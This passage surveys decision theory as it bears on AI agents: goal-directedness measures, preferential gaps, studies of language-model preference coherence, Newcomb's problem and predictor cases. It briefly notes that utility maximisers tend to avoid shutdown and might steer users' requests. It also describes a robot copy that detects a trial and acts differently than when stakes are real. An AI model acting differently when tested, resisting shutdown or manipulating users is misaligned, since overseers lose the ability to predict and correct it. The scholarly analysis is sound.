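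Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure the difference between the twitching agent and a purposeful one. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from two processes, for example picking a policy at random, and picking a reward function at random and then solving for a near-optimal policy. The more likely the policy is under the second process relative to the first, the more goal-directed it is considered. They also use sparse reward functions, which reward only some states, because these tend to require planning ahead. In randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions, policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. The measure is not trivial because, although almost any policy is optimal for some contrived reward function, few are optimal for many simple ones.

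### Is coherence a good target for designers?

If capable systems need not be coherent, designers can choose whether to build agents whose preferences form a single complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they often should not. Their first reason is faithfulness. People have not settled how to compare some careers or forms of society, and an assistant with complete preferences might steer them towards its own answer. Their second reason is safety, since maximisers of a wide range of utility functions seek power over their surroundings and avoid shutdown.

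Their alternative is a tool with only local preferences. A route planner, for example, weighs time against distance when computing a route but has no preference about whether anyone requests one. Most existing AI systems are local in this sense because they cannot represent the wider world. A general-purpose assistant can, so its designers would have to make it local deliberately.

An obvious method is to give the assistant a reward that depends on its current instruction. This fails if the assistant adds up rewards over time. With *s* for the state of the world and *c* for the instruction in force, it then maximises

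U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Suppose an assistant scores 10 for summarising a document and 4 for debugging a program. It then has an incentive to talk its user out of asking for debugging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose preferential gaps instead. The assistant would have complete preferences among the ways of carrying out a given schedule of instructions, and none between different schedules. If asked to debug, it would do so as well as it could, without preferring to be asked for a summary. The proposal extends Thornley's design for the shutdown button, so it presumably also needs extra rules about lotteries.

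People who keep the standard defend it in several ways. One argument is that dropping the formalism may only hide the danger, because whatever makes a system good at steering the future will do so whether or not its designers write down a utility function. Another is that a maximiser can be safe if it is uncertain which utility function to maximise and looks to people for evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that globally coherent agents might be aligned this way, and claim only that there are other options.

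Another answer, which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) give in *Incoherent Values?*, is that we cannot trust an agent outside the situations where we tested it if its choices in one situation don't help us predict its choices in the next. This is a strong argument for consistency, but it doesn't show that preferences must be complete, because an assistant that reliably has no preference between schedules is also predictable.

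### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can now test how far existing systems fit the theory. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They asked in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

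P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled gap into a probability.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if the choices were random. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

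One disturbing result was that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether this ranking depends on the response format. GPT-4o again ranked countries on a four-point scale that required it to favour one side, but it consistently valued all lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so in 48% to 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. Models might have been trained to answer neutrally even when they have a preference, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. But forced choice cannot show whether a preference is real, because it produces a ranking even when the model has none.

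This is a particular problem for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures it by how likely a model is to pick something on the menu. A model with many preferential gaps could pass both tests, since neither checks what happens when one option improves slightly.

Pooling answers can also create order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and each model answered twelve sets of questions. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin tosses over the 21 pairs of principles would yield a ranking in only about one set in 400. But only 8 sets passed a stricter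 test that required at least 90% agreement with the ranking on every pair.

Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When they averaged all the results, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same clear hierarchy. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues read each model's first word, before any reasoning, so the models might do better if they could reason first.

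Ajayi and colleagues tested that, along with the claim that coherence grows with scale. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of the outcome, so its rate of choosing the outcome should never fall as the versions improve. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. The table gives the pass rates for models tested both with and without reasoning.

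| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5, and the mid-sized GPT-5.4 beat the full-sized one in both conditions. A dip of one answer in twenty counts as a failure, which makes the test harsh on small fluctuations. But it is lenient towards models whose answers barely change, since one that always gives the same answer passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first partly because its curves were unusually flat. Most sequences rose overall, so the models were responding to the improvements, though unevenly.

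The inconsistencies extend to amounts of money. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and both cost $250, the second could rise by $80 before the person stopped preferring it. The models' answers to the two kinds of question persistently disagreed, and no single utility function reproduced them. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they bear more on the use of models as advisers than on the models' own preferences.

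Researchers can measure incoherence in credences as the profit from a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of movements in share prices. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two mutually exclusive events, but 0.8167 to the claim that one or the other would happen. A bettor could buy bets on the first two and sell a bet on the third, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 per unit staked. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That fits the weaker forecast that making a system more competent also removes inconsistencies, even though nobody was betting against these models. But adding irrelevant details to the question could make the same model's answers ten times as incoherent.

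The forecast is about actions, and even a consistent ranking may have little influence on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was promised preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

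A direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models were able to do better. The promise also affected their work, which got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by forced choice do not necessarily motivate a model elsewhere. But their experiment concerns only effort, and they cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict both their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

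## Newcomb's problem and two meanings of expectation

Consistent preferences do not determine how an agent should calculate expected utility when someone has predicted its choice. The delivery robot faced this difficulty with the caretaker's waxed floor. Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, shows it in a simpler form. Nozick (1969) introduced the problem to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

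You are in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor examined you earlier. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Nobody can change the contents now. The predictor is right with probability *R*, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

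| Your choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey, 39% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

### Two calculations

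Suppose that your utility is proportional to the money you get. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. If you take one box, the predictor probably foresaw it, so the opaque box is full with probability *R*. If you take both, it is full with probability 1 − *R*. The expected winnings are

One box: R × 1,000,000
Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

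When *R* is 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expectation whenever *R* is above 0.5005, so an agent that follows EDT takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) weights outcomes by what the act would bring about, holding fixed what it cannot affect. Your choice can't affect what is already in the box, so you use the same credence *c* that the box is full for both options:

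One box: c × 1,000,000
Both boxes: 1,000 + c × 1,000,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *c* is, and *R* does not appear in the calculation at all.

The general formulas differ in the same way. With *A* for the agent's act and *U* for its utility, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

EDT: E(U | A = a)
CDT: E(U(a))

The expected utility of an act *a*, U(a), can mean two things. It can be the utility expected given the information that the agent does *a*, or the utility expected if an outside intervention set the act to *a* and changed nothing else except through the act's effects. The two can differ a great deal. For example, people who carry umbrellas encounter more rain than people who don't, but handing someone an umbrella does not make it rain.

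Causal decision theorists often write their formula as a sum over dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. In the version that Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives,

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

where *K* runs over these hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has two of them, one with the box full and one with it empty. P(K) is the agent's credence in the hypothesis, not its credence given the act.

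Both rules tell the agent to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT this way, adding only that the probabilities depend on the option causally rather than just evidentially. The coherence arguments for von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms give no reason to prefer one rule to the other, because two agents can satisfy all four, rank all lotteries identically, and still disagree about which lottery they would get by taking one box. If *R* is 0.9 and your credence that the box is full is 0.5, taking one box is a lottery with a 90% chance of a million dollars according to EDT, and a 50% chance according to CDT.

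Savage's theorem requires states that are independent of the agent's acts, but the contents of the opaque box are independent of your choice only causally, not probabilistically. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem used this probabilistic dependence to reject the argument that taking both boxes must be better because it is better in each column of the table. The same magazine column included the question of what you should do if you know that other people can see into the opaque box from behind.

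### A harmless habit that is bad news

The usual case against EDT is a medical one. The woman who enjoys smoking is again deciding whether to quit, but this time smoking is harmless. Smokers die young more often only because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. With the same figures as before (half of smokers and a fifth of non-smokers die early), EDT again seems to give smoking 55 and quitting 72, which means she should quit. But quitting would no longer improve her health. If *p* is her credence that she will die early, CDT gives smoking 100 − 90*p* and quitting 90 − 90*p*, so smoking is always better by 10. Philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem generally agree that she should smoke.

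Defenders of EDT reply that she has more evidence than these statistics take into account. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, she can notice whether she has the desire. Once she knows that she has it, actually smoking tells her nothing more:

P(early death | craving, smokes) = P(early death | craving, quits)

Because she is already aware of the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer. Her probability of early death is the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking is also the better choice under EDT. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

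In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal suspects that people judge the case by causal intuition and only afterwards use the defence to remove causation from their reasoning. He also describes a variant in which the defence fails. Everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke, but the lesion affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason according to CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to abstain. There is no distinctive craving to notice, so the woman gets evidence about whether she has the lesion only by making up her mind. EDT then seems to imply that she should abstain, but Neal thinks she should still smoke.

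Two philosophers have denied that such a lesion is possible. Arif Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and that their decision rule could not explain this because EDT and CDT agree when the correlation is unknown. Ellery Eells argues that rational people all use the same correct rule, so a lesion could not make them use different ones. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everyone knows about the correlation, and that decades of argument have shown that careful people can stay mistaken about decision theory for a long time.

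She would smoke whatever a test for the lesion showed, so Neal considers it irrational for her to pay a small fee for one. He thinks she would pay if she followed EDT. This is right if paying, like abstaining, is a sign of not having the lesion. She would then expect a utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82, minus the fee, compared with 72 for abstaining without the test. Ahmed, discussing a similar test for Newcomb's problem, replies that the agent faces a different problem once it learns the result, because its choice is then no longer a symptom. This reply is consistent, but it means that an agent may pay for information knowing that it will act the same way whatever it learns.

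Screening off can also occur in Newcomb's problem. In a story that Neal takes from another paper, the contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and the predictor asked her only whether she was one. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so under EDT she should also take both boxes. The two rules conflict only if her choice is still evidence about the box after she has taken into account everything else she knows about herself.

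### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers argue that taking one box is rational because people who do so end up richer. If the predictor is 90% accurate, they leave with $900,000 on average, while people who take both boxes leave with $101,000.

Two-boxers answer that they were offered less. Out of a thousand one-boxers, about 900 had a full box, compared with about 100 out of a thousand two-boxers. Whether the box was full or empty, those who took both left with $1,000 more than those who took only the opaque box. As Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarises this position, the predictor has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions, but by the time you choose, the box is already full or empty. Two-boxers can add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever was inside.

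*Two-boxing is irrational*, a philosopher's defence of one-boxing, argues that once you expect to take both boxes, the only aim that could justify doing so is to get more than you would by taking one, and that this aim is not intelligible. A two-boxer will probably see nothing wrong with this aim, since people often choose an option because they would be worse off with the alternative.

The argument from results compares everyone who takes one box with everyone who takes two, while the reply compares people who had the same amount in front of them. EDT and CDT disagree about whether to hold the contents of the box fixed, and therefore about which comparison is relevant. The average winnings alone can't show which theory is right, but they do matter to someone who can still influence the prediction. If you could commit yourself to taking one box before the predictor examined you, the commitment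 would help cause the million to be there, and CDT would recommend it.

### Predictors that could exist

Nozick thought that people would disagree about the problem only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and points out that EDT favours one box at much lower accuracies. A predictor therefore doesn't need extraordinary powers to make the two rules conflict. Neal describes one that uses only ordinary statistics, such as where people were born, whether they have studied philosophy, and how large their brains are.

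The predictor sorts people into categories and estimates what share of each would take one box. Suppose 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's category, it predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers correctly. It can make these rates equal, at about 77% of each group, by forecasting one box for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first.

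To collect the data, the predictor has to deceive people. It tells a first group that its accuracy is, say, 80%, watches what they do with real money, and works out what accuracy it could have achieved. If the two figures don't match, it claims a lower accuracy to a new group, and repeats this until the claim is true. Nobody is likely to pay for this, but it requires no new technology.

An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 came fairly close to a real Newcomb's problem. They told 40 people that a program had predicted whether they would take only a box that might hold 250 points or also take a second box holding 20 points. Participants were told that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, but only 17% of two-boxers had. On those figures, taking one box had an expected value of 230 points and taking both had 62.5. 65% of the participants took one box.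 The program did not exist, and the stakes were only about a dollar. But Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on participants' earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of their choices. That figure is probably too high, as Neal notes, because they selected the rule using the same 40 people.

It is harder to make sure that the predictor's overall accuracy, *R*, applies to you. If you know your category and what the predictor forecasts for it, your choice tells you nothing new about the prediction. If you don't know your category and have no other relevant information, you should give the prediction probability *R* of being right. Private knowledge can lower this probability. In one of Neal's calculations, a predictor is 70% accurate overall, and you have a trait that it ignores and only a fifth of people share. You should then give the prediction about a 56% chance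 of being right, which is still high enough for EDT to favour one box.

Neal argues that you should still take both boxes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, reading, food and perhaps bowling scores. The predictor uses some of this information to forecast your choice with 80% accuracy. You don't know what links your choice to the forecast. It might be a book you read as a child, or an argument about predestination you heard at church. But he thinks that if you knew the whole causal story, you would clearly see that you should take both boxes, just as the woman in the medical case should smoke. Since you should take both boxes under every possible causal story, you should also do so when you don't know which story is correct.

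An evidential decision theorist will disagree with this last step. Learning the whole story would destroy the evidence that your choice now provides, so what you should do afterwards need not be what you should do before. Neal has not refuted that position, but his case involves no science fiction, which makes it harder to defend the position by saying that our intuitions are unreliable in science-fiction cases.

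He puts more pressure on EDT with an impersonal version of the problem. Suppose 80% of the adults in Toronto would make the same choice, but you don't know which choice it is. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves every box empty otherwise. If you think the two possibilities equally likely and regard yourself as typical, then the probability that the boxes are full, given that you take one, is

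(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT tells you to take one box, as it does in the standard problem. But everyone in Toronto has the same amount in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The argument from results therefore doesn't support taking one box here.

An election gives a similar result. Suppose you are both tolerant and conscientious, and you favour the liberal candidate. Tolerant people tend to support the liberal, while conscientious people tend to support the conservative. You think your decision whether to vote indicates what other conscientious people will do, but not what anyone else will do. Voting is then evidence that more of your opponents will turn out, which under EDT is a reason to stay at home. Under CDT, a purely selfish person should probably also stay at home, but only because voting takes time and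 one vote is so unlikely to change the result. Neal finds the evidential reason bizarre, and it does seem harder to accept than the evidential reason for taking one box.

### When the chooser may be the simulation

Neal thinks near-perfect prediction is different, because a person's choice might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. To be 99.99% accurate, the predictor would have to scan the person's brain and simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a simulation that reproduces someone's thoughts closely enough is conscious. If you know the predictor works this way, you can't tell whether you are the person who will get the money or the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box.

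The causal calculation now gives a different answer. If you are the real person, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With equal credence in the two possibilities, the expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

So CDT recommends one box, as EDT does. On Neal's account, CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, and the appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is almost infallible is no evidence for EDT. Accuracy matters here only because of what it implies about the predictor's method. Ahmed is on the other side of the debate, but in a 2015 paper listed in PhilPapers' *causal decision theory*, he too argues that infallibility makes no difference in itself, and that it is irrational to think it does.

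Neal's result depends on the simulation caring about how much money the real person gets. If it cared only about itself, its choice would make no difference to its own fate. You would then do best to assume you are the real person, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being that has your thoughts and, for all it knows, might be you. He also accepts that a simulation might be accurate without being conscious. He would treat that case like prediction from categories and take both boxes.

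The real person and the simulations do not have to count as a single chooser. If the predictor runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose, and each can make its own random choice, the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it comes from letting the simulations' choices differ from the real person's.

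The least certain part of the argument concerns predictors that are too accurate to rely on broad categories but do not create a conscious simulation. Neal says it is hard to know whether such predictors are possible. If they are, CDT would still recommend taking both boxes. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of a decision procedure wherever that procedure is used, might then have an advantage.

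### Scoring a decision theory by its results

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that philosophers often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes using a structural-equation model, in which each equation calculates one variable from its causes and some independent random factors. To model an intervention, we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value. Each agent is one setting of all the random factors, so the model describes a population of agents.

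For Newcomb's problem, let *A* be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let *Y* be 1 if the predictor forecasts both and 0 otherwise. With *x* for the small sum and *z* for the large one, the agent's utility is

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

The act does not affect the prediction, because the prediction comes first. But the agent's decision theory may affect both. For instance, someone who habitually uses causal decision theory might have eye movements or brain activity that differ from other people's when the predictor examines them.

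Sjölander scores a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow it, through education for example. He assumes that the agents' beliefs about the population are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Everyone following CDT then gets *x* for certain, plus *z* if the predictor forecasts one box. Everyone following EDT gets only *z*, and only if the predictor forecasts one box. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast. CDT scores higher if

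Δ < x / z

With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, *x*/*z* is 0.001. So EDT has the higher expected payoff if switching to it from CDT would raise the probability of a one-boxing forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and CDT does if the decision theory has no effect on the forecast.

For Neal's predictor, the answer seems to depend on when it collects its data. If it has already finished, and uses only traits like birthplace and height, then teaching people CDT will not change its forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT wins. If it collects new data after the lessons, it will learn that everyone now takes both boxes, and EDT will do far better.

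Sjölander also proposes a third rule, personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise its own utility under an intervention instead of the population's average utility. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the rest. If everyone followed CDT as he defines it, everyone would smoke, and 40% would regret it. Under personal decision theory, only the 60% who benefit would smoke. He proves, under two assumptions, that no decision theory scores higher than personal decision theory.

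The theorem assumes, first, that agents' beliefs are correct. For personal decision theory, this means that each agent knows how much utility each act would give it, so it is unsurprising that no rule does better than choosing the best act. The theorem also assumes that a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Newcomb's problem violates this second assumption if the predictor can detect how people reason, so the theorem does not show which rule is best there.

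The score is useful for choosing how a population, or a line of machines, will make decisions, but it doesn't settle what an individual should do once the boxes are in place. A causal decision theorist could agree that schools should teach people to take one box and still take both boxes themselves.

### Predicting a program

Newcomb's problem is fanciful largely because human beings are hard to copy. Even with a perfect scanner, quantum physics does not allow anyone to duplicate an unknown physical state exactly without disturbing it. Software doesn't have this problem, because digital computers are designed to make copying possible. As Neal points out, a predictor could copy an artificial agent's entire state, run the copy on a faster computer, and see what it chooses before the original starts to deliberate. If the original's surroundings are also artificial, with no live video from outside,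 for example, the copy can have exactly the same inputs and the prediction can be perfect.

A less complete copy may be enough, since the two rules conflict at any accuracy above 0.5005. A developer might predict the agent's choice by reading its program or records of its earlier choices. But the agent may also know those records. If it knows that its version nearly always takes both boxes, it is in the position of the philosophy student and may learn nothing more about the prediction from its own choice.

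Neal leaves open whether an artificial agent should choose as a person should. His case for one-boxing treats the simulation and the original as two conscious beings, for instance, but it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two beings or one. A developer who predicts the agent's choice by reading its program does not create a second chooser, so CDT would still recommend taking both boxes, however accurate the prediction.

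Running a copy also works as a prediction method only if the copy can't tell that it is a copy. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the delivery robot in a morning trial, with the parcel tray empty, and later offers the real robot the two boxes with the tray loaded. A robot that notices the difference can take one box in the trial, which causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and then take both boxes when the money is real. CDT recommends this if the copy cares what the real robot gets, and the trial then no longer predicts what the real robot will do.

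## Choices that undermine themselves and bets that exploit them

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to choose. In some other problems, CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to choose, and someone who can predict the choice may be able to make money from it.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978, adapting an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there, because Death's appointment book already listed Aleppo. The book is based on predictions made weeks earlier, and a person dies only if it names the city they are in.

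Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add numbers. You value your life at $1,000, the trip to Aleppo costs $1, and Death's predictions are perfect. Let *p* be your credence that you will stay in Damascus. It is then also your credence that Death will be there. Nothing you do now can change the book, so CDT uses *p* to evaluate both options:

Stay: (1 − p) × 1,000
Flee: p × 1,000 − 1

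| Credence that you will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.5005 | 499.50 | 499.50 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 99 |

Under CDT, you should flee if you expect to stay, but once you expect to flee, you should stay. Evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't have this problem. You die given either choice, and fleeing also costs a dollar, so you should stay.

### The psychopath button

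The man in Damascus has no safe option, so his choice of city may not seem to matter much. Andy Egan published a case in 2007 in which one option is safe. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to you, the present world 0, and your death −90. Suppose also that 95% of people who press the button are psychopaths, compared with 5% of those who don't. If you are sure you won't press it, you think you are probably not a psychopath, and pressing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 under CDT, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But if you become sure that you will press it, the value drops to 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85. CDT seems to recommend an act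 that you will regret as soon as you decide on it. Egan objects that it is irrational to choose an option when you confidently expect it to cause the worse outcome.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replies that Egan takes advice suited to your initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. Once you expect to press the button, CDT tells you not to. Armendt also distrusts the intuition that you should refrain, because it comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping. If you continue and come to expect that you will refrain, you will again think you are probably not a psychopath, and pressing will look attractive. On this account, CDT does not steadily recommend pressing, but only because it gives no steady recommendation in this case.

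Others deny that the case adds anything to the debate. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's examples refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does, and *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT using what its supporters already accept about Newcomb's problem. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon suggests that risk aversion may explain part of our reluctance to press the button. If so, the case belongs with older puzzles about risk, such as the Allais choices, which are a problem for expected utility theory in general.

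### Waiting for one's credences to settle

A choice is ratifiable if it is still best by CDT's standards once the agent is confident of making it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable. Pressing the button isn't ratifiable, and with the numbers above, refraining isn't either.

One proposed solution is to reject any option that is not ratifiable, but this rules out both pressing the button and leaving it alone. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are sceptical of such requirements because they sometimes forbid every option. Wolfgang Schwarz wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions should also cover cases where no option is ratifiable.

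Another cure is to keep deliberating. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent that notices which option currently looks better, becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose that option, and then evaluates the options again. In Death in Damascus, deliberation stops at a credence of 0.5005 in staying, where the two cities look equally good. With the figures above for the button, it stops when your credence that you will press is one in eighteen, or about 5.6%. Your credence that you are a psychopath is then 10%, so the benefits and dangers of pressing cancel out.

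Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that CDT's verdict is the one it gives at this equilibrium. Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent is always in this state, and that choosing from it amounts to choosing at random with matching probabilities. Joyce thinks an agent should use all the relevant evidence it can get for free, including evidence from its own evaluations, and may then pick any of the tied options. Armendt thinks an agent may also act before it reaches equilibrium, since deliberation takes time and the equilibrium can be hard to calculate. His practical advice is to recognise this kind of problem and just pick something.

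These accounts handle the button fairly well. According to Schwarz, CDT requires you to become undecided about pressing the button, not to press it. Soares and Levinstein, who reject CDT, agree that this is close to the right answer, although you might still press with a small probability. The result in Damascus is less satisfying. An agent that chooses in line with its equilibrium credences will pay a dollar to flee almost half the time, and will die every time. At equilibrium, each city's expected value under CDT is $499.50, even though the agent knows it will die in either one.

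### Randomising, and predictors who punish it

The man could toss a coin to decide where to go. If Death can't foresee how it lands, he has a 50% chance of survival, and the plan is ratifiable. But CDT gives him no reason to prefer the coin. In a variant by Arif Ahmed, the trip to Aleppo is free, and a stranger offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Without it, he is certain to die. CDT values using the coin at $499, but it always values going to at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so it recommends against buying the coin. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many cases like Egan's, the appeal to randomised decisions depends on miscalculating expected utility.

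Randomising fails if the predictor punishes it. Paul Weirich imagines a case in which Death knows if the man leaves the choice to chance, and then ignores the appointment book and finds him wherever he is. Tossing a coin is then fatal and unratifiable, so an agent that refuses all unratifiable options has none left. Deliberation may still lead to an equilibrium, but the agent must then break the tie without using chance, and Death may foresee how it will do so.

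Schwarz describes a case where deliberating is dangerous, because Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister is watching and will kill you at once if you become unsure what you will do. You should presumably commit to one of the cities straight away, although neither choice is ratifiable. Armendt points out that stories like these restrict the agent's options from outside, but he warns against "solving" a problem by adding an option it did not include, such as tossing a coin.

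### The adversarial offer

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that they were offered less money than one-boxers and made the best of it. That defence is unavailable if they lose money they could have kept by walking away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be correct. The buyer cares only about expected winnings and can't randomise in a way that the seller is unable to foresee.

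Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would take neither. Box 1 contains money if she predicted either of the other two choices, and the same is true of box 2:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. A buyer who follows CDT values the contents of that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it.

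The seller calculates that, whichever box the buyer chooses, there is only a 25% chance that she mispredicted and put money in it. She receives $1 and expects to give away 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, for an expected profit of $0.25. A buyer who follows EDT uses the same 25% and declines the offer. Once he has paid, the CDT buyer also agrees with the seller, because he then treats his own choice as evidence. None of his three options is ratifiable. If he is confident that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is confident that he will buy neither, both boxes probably contain money.

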